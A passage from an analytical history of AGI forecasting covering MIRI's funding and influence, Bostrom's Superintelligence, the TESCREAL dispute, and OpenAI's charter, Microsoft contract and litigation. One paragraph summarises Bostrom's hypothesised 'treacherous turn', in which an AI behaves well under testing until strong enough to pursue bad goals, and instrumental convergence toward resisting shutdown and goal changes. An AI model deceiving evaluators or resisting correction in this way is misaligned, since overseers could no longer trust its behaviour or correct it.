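The institute needed money and respectability. Its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (May 2004), announced an advocacy director and said that one new staff member would build "a larger and more cohesive community" with the resources to develop Friendly AI. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the executive director Tyler Emerson launched the Singularity Summit and moved the institute to the San Francisco Bay Area, and in the same years the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel became a key donor and public advocate. MIRI's list of top donors credits Thiel with about $1.6 million in total. An encyclopedia entry reposted in 2011 as *Singularity Institute* lists Kurzweil among the directors and Thiel and Bostrom among the advisers.

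The summits put the institute's staff on the same programme as established scientists, in front of investors. In 2010 Legg and his business partner Demis Hassabis came to the San Francisco summit looking for an investor in a company that would build AGI. The New York Times reported that Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, whose fund put in about $2.25 million and became DeepMind's first major investor. Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported £400 million.

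Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", citing his help with DeepMind's funding and his influence on the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic, and the researchers who made neural networks work have a far better claim to that description. But Yudkowsky's help with funding mattered, because few investors in 2010 would listen to a plan to build AGI and his institute knew one who would.

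Yudkowsky was meanwhile gaining readers through Overcoming Bias, a blog that Bostrom's institute at Oxford sponsored, and LessWrong, a forum about reasoning well that he founded in 2009. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to improve through many firms trading with one another and doubted that one small project could suddenly overtake the world. MIRI, Yudkowsky's employer, published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) and described him in the book as "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI and recursive self-improvement", though very few people were working on either subject.

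Outsiders were unsure how to judge him. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) records that several people had asked the charity evaluator whether the institute deserved a donation. Its writer knew about the subject only from the two blogs and from talking to the institute's president. In 2012 GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a long answer concluding that it did not. One of his reasons was that the institute had no impressive endorsements from people qualified to judge its work.

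### What an Oxford post and a university press changed

Bostrom came from the same circles as Yudkowsky. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association to promote using technology to enhance human beings. He also had a doctorate in philosophy and had published in journals, and in 2005 he set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Oxford University Press published his *Superintelligence* in 2014.

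Yudkowsky's ideas had influenced the book, but Bostrom arranged the material as a connected argument with names for its parts. He began with the speed of an explosion:

dI/dt = O/R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is "optimisation power", the amount of skilled effort going into improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making a further improvement. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, O grows in proportion to I. If R stays constant, growth is exponential, which is the p = 1 case from the first section. If R rises in proportion to I, progress is only linear, and for p to exceed 1, R has to fall as the system gets better. Bostrom gave some reasons to expect low recalcitrance, for example that plenty of hardware might already exist by the time the right software is written, but he had no measurements. He named the premise that Good left out, but it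 remained about as uncertain as before.

The rest of the argument concerns what a superintelligent machine would do. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. Instrumental convergence is the idea that most goals give a machine reason to stay switched on, gather resources and prevent anyone from changing its goals. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a weak machine with bad goals has reason to behave well until it is strong enough to pursue them openly. Good behaviour in tests would then be poor evidence of safety. If this is right, judging the danger depends less on observation than people normally suppose, and more on abstract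 reasoning about machines that don't yet exist.

Bostrom also reported a survey on when machines would match people at most professions. The median estimate was a 50% chance by 2040. Of the 170 respondents, 115 had attended one of two conferences, on AGI or on the theory of AI, that were likely to attract people who took the question seriously.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that the book "gave academic respectability to scenarios that had previously lived in science fiction" although it contained no technical AI research. That is a fair account of its reception. An Oxford post and publication by a university press show that other scholars think the author competent in philosophy, but they aren't evidence for a forecast about machine learning. O'Sullivan is less careful when he credits von Neumann with the idea of machines that improve their own design, which does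 not appear in Ulam's recollection.

Bostrom warned in the preface that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong". Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* complains that such qualifications protect him from criticism, and that readers forget them once the frightening scenario takes hold. Bostrom's admirers did lose sight of these qualifications. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking, Tim Berners-Lee and the astronomer Martin Rees encouraged people to take the danger seriously, and Hillary Clinton wrote that each visit to Silicon Valley during the 2016 campaign left her more alarmed.

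None of them was an expert in machine learning, and two people who were, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, played the danger down. But in 2023 Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton said publicly that they had come to fear it. That May, they and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen quoted it to the European Parliament in September. In October Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, said that in the most extreme cases humanity might lose control of AI completely, and a few days later he hosted the first international summit on AI safety.

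### Argument, early warning and independence

Kurzweil could point to his inventions and graphs, but Yudkowsky and Bostrom had neither and relied on the quality of their reasoning. Anyone can check an argument, whoever made it, which is how Yudkowsky could get a hearing without a degree. But readers can check only the logic this way, and careful definitions cannot settle empirical questions such as how fast AI improves and what goals it picks up in training.

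Recent work relies more on experiments. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026), a sociological study, describes how safety researchers use stress tests and small-scale demonstrations of misbehaviour to make speculative dangers tangible. Outsiders can repeat these experiments, but they still have to judge whether a staged test is good evidence about a far more powerful system.

Supporters also point out, correctly, that the institute worked on controlling superintelligence years before almost anyone else, and Yudkowsky deserves credit for picking an important question. His answers did less well. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 post for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, the researcher Ben Garfinkel thought newcomers to the movement knew Yudkowsky's successes but had never heard of his failures. The target date of 2010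 is one failure, and the seed AI is at least a partial one, because today's systems got their abilities from enormous training runs at rich companies, not by starting as small programs that rewrote their own code.

MIRI also draws authority from its independence from commerce. It sells no AI, and the policy it now recommends would wreck the business of the companies that do. Its donors' interests are more mixed. Thiel profited from DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has supported MIRI for years, also invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in 2021. A charity also has its own interests, since people give more readily to prevent a disaster that seems close. This is not evidence of bad faith at MIRI, but if a company's share price is a reason to discount its forecasts, these interests are a reason to discount MIRI's somewhat.

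### Where the money and the people went

By July 2022 MIRI had received over $14.7 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's page on the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Two smaller funders with similar aims had given nearly $900,000 and over $670,000. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Karnofsky, who in 2012 had advised against giving to MIRI, helped found Open Philanthropy and ran it for years.

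MIRI was far from the largest recipient. The table adds sums from the funders' own announcements and from Politico's reporting in 2023.

| Recipient | Source of the money | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Open Philanthropy, grant, 2017 | $30 million |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | Open Philanthropy, grant, 2019 | $55 million |
| Horizon fellowships in Congress and federal agencies | Open Philanthropy, grant, 2022 | nearly $3 million |
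| RAND Corporation | Open Philanthropy, grants, 2023 | over $15 million |
| Anthropic | Sam Bankman-Fried's companies, investment, 2022 | about $500 million |

The grant to OpenAI came with a seat on its board for Karnofsky, who later went to work at Anthropic. Jason Matheny ran the American intelligence agencies' research fund and then the Georgetown centre, before working on technology policy in the Biden White House. In 2022 he became head of RAND, which helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. O'Sullivan quotes him as saying that effective altruists in government can "pick low-hanging fruit". Paul Christiano led research on controlling language models at OpenAI, and in 2024 became head of safety at the American government's AI Safety Institute.

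*Field Building Analysis*, a machine-compiled wiki that draws on counts by people in the field, reports about 1,100 full-time workers in AI safety in 2025 and $110–130 million a year in charitable funding. That funding is very little compared with what AI companies spend, but it buys a good deal of access in a policy area with few specialists. Fellowships and grants show that people with these views took part in policy discussions, but not whether officials changed course because of them. Industry lobbyists also use fellowships and grants to gain access.

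The most detailed study of how the AI safety field sustains itself is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues connected with Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what counts as knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues examined how this works in web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They give the example of an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, moves on to the forums, decides to work on AI risk, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums.

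Ahmed and colleagues conclude that recruitment and research reinforce each other, and that members spread across companies, universities and policy organisations keep the community's ideas circulating. Their evidence explains well how a conviction can last and spread, but it is weaker on whether this field is unusual, because they deliberately left out rival communities and most new disciplines also recruit students and award prizes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a drawback of building an intellectual community outside the universities, which is that researchers who shed academic baggage may also lose some academic strengths.

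Members of the community also disagree with one another. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with seventeen people in the field, some of whom rejected its standard story. Its author warns that the sample is loose and that readers should not rely heavily on the results.

### The TESCREAL dispute

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who was once a longtermist, offer a much more hostile explanation in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter enormously in ethics. Jaiswal (2025) summarizes their claims in a piece also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

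They begin by arguing that all seven movements grew out of or alongside transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed, and that the same people appear in several of them. This is plainly correct for the leading figures. Yudkowsky was an Extropian and a singularitarian before he founded the Rationalist community, and the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. But much of modern statistics, including the correlation coefficient, also comes from eugenicists, and that origin doesn't make it unsound.

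Gebru and Torres argue that the discriminatory attitudes have survived too. They cite a preoccupation with IQ, support for the writer Charles Murray, and offensive statements by prominent members. Their evidence includes a 1996 email to the Extropians in which Bostrom called black people less intelligent and used a racial slur. He apologised for it in 2023. This evidence is a serious reason to ask whom these people have in mind when they speak of humanity's future, though it doesn't help determine whether an AI system will resist being switched off. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that their picture of that future leaves out black and other marginalised people.

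Gebru and Torres's boldest claim is that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, with the help of tens of billions of dollars from sympathetic billionaires. They allow that many people who work on AGI hold none of the seven views. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, replies that the label lumps together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky would halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen, who is also given the label, thinks that delay causes deaths. *Against TESCREALISM* adds that Democratic politics are also influential in AI, yet nobody includes them in the bundle.

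Brennan concedes that the term has a use. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that AI will soon transform everything, just as Republicans and Democrats both take elections and free speech for granted and so would look much alike to a medieval peasant. The term is therefore better for explaining shared assumptions than for predicting what anyone will do. DeepMind's history shows that these ideas helped start the AI race, but they are hardly needed to explain why Microsoft or Google stayed in it once there was money to be made.

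Torres also warns that people who believe in a future paradise may sacrifice the living to reach it. Brennan answers that philosophers of every school discuss repugnant thought experiments without acting on them, and that large effective-altruist funders also spend on present-day poverty. He adds that fear of AI rests mostly on a factual belief. Someone who expects AI to cause extinction within thirty years doesn't need a special theory about unborn people to be worried. The left-wing futurists James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, guests on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025), call the thesis a conspiracy theory that ignores the progressive side of each movement. The conspiracy label goes too far, since Gebru and Torres work from published writings and known financial links and don't allege a secret plan.

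In a late 2023 survey by AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median respondent put the probability of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5%. Only about 15% of those invited responded, and AI Impacts has had effective-altruist funding. Even allowing for possible bias from both, worry about such outcomes has spread well beyond the seven movements.

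Independently of the intellectual history it traces, the paper argues that engineers can test a bridge or a drug for a stated purpose, but nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build systems with defined uses. MIRI reaches much the same practical conclusion about AGI from premises that Gebru and Torres reject.

### From a bestseller to a call for prohibition

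In 2024 MIRI announced that it was moving from technical research to public communication and policy. It now says that its efforts failed, that the leading companies will build smarter-than-human AI before anyone knows how to control it, and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until someone has worked that out.

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They argue that engineers can't specify a modern AI system's goals because they train it without designing its inner workings. Training rewards certain behaviour, and the system may end up with goals that only happened to produce that behaviour. The mismatch does little harm while the system is weak, but once the system is stronger than humanity, people won't get a second chance to correct it. Yudkowsky wrote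 in 2001 that designers must make no irrecoverable errors, but at that time he thought they could meet this standard.

The book became a New York Times bestseller, with praise from Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and the actor Stephen Fry. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, objected that its argument relies on a sudden jump in AI ability, whereas developers may be able to learn from many weaker systems along the way. How much they could learn depends on whether weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones, and on whether companies would slow down when they saw a failure.

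In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning charity that the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed it. So did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who was national security adviser to President Obama. More than 100,000 people have signed in total. Few of the famous signatories could judge the technical case, but they agree on almost nothing else, and such broad support may matter more to elected politicians than technical arguments such as the orthogonality thesis.

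No head of a leading AI company signed the statement. As of 2026, MIRI still calls for a halt, and its proposals are stricter than the statement. A draft treaty its researchers published in November 2025 would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what outside analysts think OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. Under that limit, Google DeepMind, which found its first major investor through MIRI's conference, could not train another model like those it sells.

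## OpenAI's charter and its contract with Microsoft

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its founders thought AGI might be close and feared that Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, would control it alone. Over the next eight years, they wrote this expectation about AGI into a charter, the terms they offered investors and a contract with Microsoft, so money and ownership came to depend on that forecast.

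The LessWrong post *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* collects many of the founders' early emails, which became public when Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued OpenAI. The record is incomplete because lawyers selected most of the emails and OpenAI published others that help its case. But the founders wrote them to persuade one another, years before the lawsuit.

### A laboratory to get there before Google

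In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI. He thought it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hold its technology for the world through a nonprofit. A month later he suggested five people from the technology business to govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. The five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer was not obvious.

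Altman's reasoning overlooks the possibility that, even if AGI is inevitable and Google would be a bad owner, a second laboratory could make things worse by starting a race. In January 2016 an unnamed correspondent warned Musk that releasing AI openly might increase the danger, and sent a blog post about a "hard takeoff", meaning a sudden intelligence explosion. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, answered that the "Open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He said that sharing research helped with recruitment for the time being, but that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. Musk replied "Yup". The founders now had a reason, based on the intelligence explosion, to keep their research to themselves. They didn't entirely hide this view, since Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted a milder version of Sutskever's answer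 for Wired that March.

Fear of DeepMind also affected what OpenAI spent. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He had already told the others to announce $1 billion in funding commitments, because $100 million would sound hopeless compared with Google and Facebook. He contributed $38 million himself, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

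The mission helped with hiring. OpenAI paid its founding researchers $275,000 a year plus some Y Combinator stock, although one of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. But the founders had also raised everyone's salary by $100,000 the day after the launch, after hearing that DeepMind was preparing large counter-offers.

### Why the founders wanted a for-profit company

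By 2017 the founders believed they needed far more money than donors would give, and Sutskever used a forecast to argue for raising it. In July he told Musk and Brockman that hardware for neural networks would probably become ten times faster every year for four or five years. He expected that robotics should be "completely solved" within three years. In as little as four years, he thought, a single overnight experiment might have enough computing power to produce AGI, and finding the right algorithm would take another two to four years. That put AGI at around 2023 to 2025, for less than $10 billion of hardware.

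Robotics is still unsolved, and the cost estimate was much too low. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft, though much of that computing will serve customers. But Sutskever was right that progress would depend on enormous amounts of computing power, which many academics doubted at the time.

OpenAI (2024) claims that Musk also wanted a for-profit arm, and it has published messages and a company registration that support this. He had the company registered in September 2017. He asked for a majority of the shares and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", although he expected his share of the board's votes to fall to about a quarter as the board grew.

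Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting, but on 20 September they wrote to Musk that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that he was afraid of Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, creating an "AGI dictatorship", and said it would be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. They were refusing their largest donor by citing the fear that had brought him into the project. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. Musk broke off the talks the same day.

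Brockman described the value of the mission most openly in January 2018, when he told Musk, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground." To keep it, he said, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, owe its duty to humanity and give governments unbiased advice, since officials often mistrusted what companies told them. He also said that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might happen within ten years, and that those people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

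This is direct evidence that a forecast of AGI helped raise money, and that the founders knew nonprofit status would make them more credible to officials. It doesn't mean that Brockman was insincere, since people who believe in a cause also have to win support for it. Musk resigned as co-chair in February, convinced that OpenAI could not compete with Google without billions of dollars a year.

### The promises in the Charter

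In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a page of principles for the years up to and including the arrival of AGI. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The draft that Altman had sent Musk a week earlier had "creative work". Removing "creative" widened the definition to cover routine jobs as well.

The definition is hard to apply because "most" work could mean most jobs, most hours worked or most wages paid, and the result depends heavily on whether physical work counts. OpenAI did not name anyone to settle these questions.

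The Charter also states that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary has a legal duty to act in someone else's interest, as a trustee does for a child who will inherit. Normally the beneficiary can sue a trustee who misbehaves, but humanity as a whole cannot sue, so in practice OpenAI's board would interpret the duty. In the same document, OpenAI gave reasons for the company to grow, writing that it expected to need substantial resources and had to be at the cutting edge of AI because work on policy and safety alone would not be enough.

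The charter's most unusual promise was that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise answers the objection that a second laboratory makes a race more likely. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close it was to AGI, and the promise could never apply while OpenAI was ahead.

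OpenAI has not invoked the promise in its Charter. In April 2026 the company issued new principles that give AGI less prominence and omit the promise, as Euronews (2026) reported. Earlier that month, Altman had written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound by the promise.

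The Charter first became contractually binding in March 2019, when OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. According to the draft announcement, all investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own everything above that. An investor who put in $10 million could therefore make up to $1 billion, so the cap mattered only to people who expected AGI to be extremely profitable.

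In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman presented the cap as a safety measure, arguing that without it the company might pursue unlimited profit and release something catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI dropped the cap in its 2025 reorganisation and gave investors ordinary shares.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and its total investment grew to about $13 billion over the following years. In return, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in its own products, but OpenAI announced that it would license only "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft would have no commercial rights to the AGI system.

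For the nonprofit, the clause was a way to keep AGI out of a large company's hands, but it also gave OpenAI bargaining power. Suppose access to OpenAI's future systems was worth $50 billion to Microsoft, and Microsoft saw a 10% chance of the board declaring AGI before the licence ran out. The expected loss would be $5 billion, and Microsoft should be willing to concede up to that much to remove the clause. At 30%, the figure would be $15 billion. Confident talk about AGI therefore strengthened OpenAI's position, as long as Microsoft believed both the forecast and the threat to invoke the clause. However, OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers, so it could not lightly take away Microsoft's rights.

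In 2023 the two companies apparently adopted a much narrower test. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, which had seen documents that OpenAI gave to investors. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Neither company has published the 2023 contract.

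If the report is right, the threshold protected Microsoft well, because the company could lose its rights only once OpenAI had a system that could earn Microsoft's full return. The threshold also has little to do with the Charter's definition of AGI. A system that outperformed people at most work might make modest profits if rivals sold something just as good, and a less able one might make large profits from advertising. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year at the time, so the board's power to declare AGI was probably worth much less than it had seemed in 2019.

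The companies revised the terms again in October 2025, as part of OpenAI's reorganisation. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and now included models built after AGI. Verification would end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030. It would also end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud service, Azure.

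The new agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI without OpenAI, which the earlier one had forbidden, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. OpenAI no longer had to offer Microsoft the first chance to supply its computing. The expert panel took away OpenAI's power to decide alone whether it had achieved AGI, which was reasonable given how much money depended on the answer. But the announcement did not define AGI or specify who would choose the experts.

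As far as is known, the panel had nothing to verify in the six months it lasted. On 27 April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison infers that the clause no longer applies. He is very probably right, though the companies did not explain what would happen to the research methods.

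| Terms | Who decides | Test for AGI | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Charter definition, in OpenAI's public statements | Rights to the AGI system |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI's board | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | Rights to the AGI system |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Not public | Exclusive rights, revenue payments, research methods |
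| April 2026 | Nobody | None announced | Nothing announced |

Commercial needs explain the last change better than any new view of AGI. Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI wanted to sell through other clouds and already had deals with Amazon and Google. Microsoft gave up exclusivity in return for payments that a declaration of AGI could not cut short. The payments remain at 20% of revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. The two companies had come to treat a clause meant to keep AGI for humanity as a term they could trade for better ones.

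### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors were entitled to do this. The nonprofit controlled the company, investors had signed papers accepting that its mission came first, and Microsoft had no seat on the board.

Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

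In their letter, employees accused the directors of telling executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This is a defensible reading of the Charter, in which OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build beneficial AGI, but hardly any employees accepted it. Many also stood to lose a lot of money, because OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

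The evidence doesn't fully support O'Sullivan's conclusion that the episode "was never about saving humanity; it was about profit". The directors gave almost no details of their complaint, and employees could sincerely believe that the mission had a better chance with Altman than with a laboratory that had lost its staff. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the decision attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about safety or the speed of development. Staff and investors therefore never had to choose between addressing a specific danger and protecting their money.

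The crisis shows how little the board could achieve through its legal powers alone. In Weber's terms, the board had legal-rational authority, while Altman's authority over the staff was closer to charismatic. The AGI clause did not help the board either, because nobody had declared AGI and Microsoft still had its licence to OpenAI's models. If Microsoft had also hired the staff, it could have continued much of the work without the nonprofit.

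### What Musk v. OpenAI decided

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, a year after founding a competing AI company, xAI. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, a gift that legally binds the recipient to a stated purpose, and that Altman and Brockman had broken it to enrich themselves. OpenAI replied that the donations had no conditions and that Musk was trying to slow down a competitor.

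OpenAI was planning to remove its business from the nonprofit's control. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block the plan while Musk's lawsuit continued. She found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but wrote that whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

OpenAI gave up that part of the plan in May, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. ProMarket's *OpenAI abandons move to for-profit status after backlash* (2025) noted that the business would still become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and that management would decide how to pursue that purpose. The nonprofit kept control and a stake that OpenAI later valued at about $130 billion, slightly less than Microsoft's $135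 billion. The attorneys general's power came from ordinary charity law, so they did not have to decide what AGI was or whether it was near. They restrained OpenAI more effectively than anything in the Charter has so far.

Before the trial the two sides argued over Brockman's private journal. In November 2017 he had written that turning the nonprofit into a for-profit company without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk's lawyers offered this as evidence of deceit. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed more of the entry and explained that Brockman was considering whether to accept Musk's demand for a commitment to the nonprofit, which he and Sutskever never gave. In the same entry, Brockman admitted that Musk could correctly say they hadn't been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit company, and planned to say only that they had concerns and wanted to see how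 fundraising went. An outsider can reasonably read the entry as the notes of someone uneasy about the plan, but that is not a legal finding.

In January 2026 the judge refused OpenAI's request to decide the case without a trial and granted part of a similar request by Microsoft, according to the order on FindLaw. Her refusal meant that a jury could reasonably find for Musk, not that she accepted his account.

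The trial opened in Oakland in late April and lasted three weeks. FOX 29's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* reported that Altman testified he believed Musk had wanted complete control of the company, and that Musk's lawyers called Altman dishonest. On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), so the three-year limit had expired. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including those against Microsoft, as filed too late.

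Both sides then claimed more than the court had decided. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports that OpenAI's lawyer said the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", and that the only question was when. But the verdict form in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) shows that the jurors answered only questions about timing. The court did not decide whether Musk's donations created a trust, or whether OpenAI betrayed the purpose for which it had accepted them. Musk announced an appeal.

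## Public essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, 2024 to January 2026

OpenAI's charter and contracts mattered mainly to the people who worked for the company or did business with it. Sam Altman has also written essays for the general public about the coming of AGI, which he published on his personal website. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic and now runs it, has done the same.

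On 23 September 2024 Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of about 1,000 words. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, highlighted its boldest forecast, that superintelligence could arrive within "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from publication would end in March 2030 and five thousand in June 2038, so the forecast covers a wide range of dates. Altman added that it might take longer but that he was "confident we'll get there", a passage Parekh quotes in the newsletter post *AI*.

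Amodei followed in October with *Machines of Loving Grace*, about 10,000 words on what AI could do for health, poverty and democracy if everything goes right. (The 2025 account of Kurzweil with the same title is a different work.)

Barkett, a researcher at Columbia University, treats the chief executive's essay as a genre. The executive addresses everyone, assumes no technical knowledge and announces neither a product nor a research result. The executive can also decide what to leave out, whereas a company that offers shares to the public must list its risks and a witness who lies to Congress can go to prison. The essay can cover subjects far from the company's expertise, and Amodei discusses courts, economic growth in Africa and the meaning of life.

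### Four operations in two essays

In February 2026 Barkett published a close reading of the two essays. Barkett argues that both use the same four rhetorical operations to help build a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared picture of a desirable future.

| Operation | *The Intelligence Age* | *Machines of Loving Grace* |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaiming the prophet's role while playing it | "It will not be an entirely positive story" | "like a prophet leading their people to salvation" |
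| Presenting AGI's arrival as natural and inevitable | "paved with compute, energy, and human will" | "this is where humanity was already headed" |
| Conceding problems within an optimistic frame | "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do" | "perhaps absurd-sounding" |
| Implying that the firm is indispensable | "we have figured out how to melt sand" | "some small role in making it real" |

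Amodei begins by explaining why he and Anthropic usually avoid talking about AI's benefits. He writes that it can sound like propaganda, and that he dislikes hearing company leaders talk like prophets. He then forecasts the end of most cancer, cures for most mental illness and a doubled human lifespan. Barkett argues that the disclaimer makes the forecasts easier to believe, because Amodei appears to have already seen through the hype. Barkett doesn't accuse him of bad faith.

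Second, the essays present decisions by companies and investors as steps in human history. Altman places the Intelligence Age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages. Amodei argues that ordinary moral intuitions lead towards democracy and the rule of law, and that AI can get people there sooner. Objectors who may simply prefer a different plan then seem to be resisting history or morality.

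In the third, the author admits a difficulty and immediately gives a reason not to worry. Altman grants that jobs will change, then points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. The fourth depends on what Altman and Amodei leave out. Their "we" can mean humanity in one sentence and AI developers in the next, neither mentions his investors, and they show readers no route to the promised future except through companies like theirs.

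Barkett's main conclusion rests on the similarity between the essays. OpenAI and Anthropic compete, take different views of risk and have good reasons to sound different. Barkett reasons that if their leaders still make the same rhetorical moves, those moves must come at least partly from the position the companies share, not only from individual personalities or publicity plans.

### Checking the quotations

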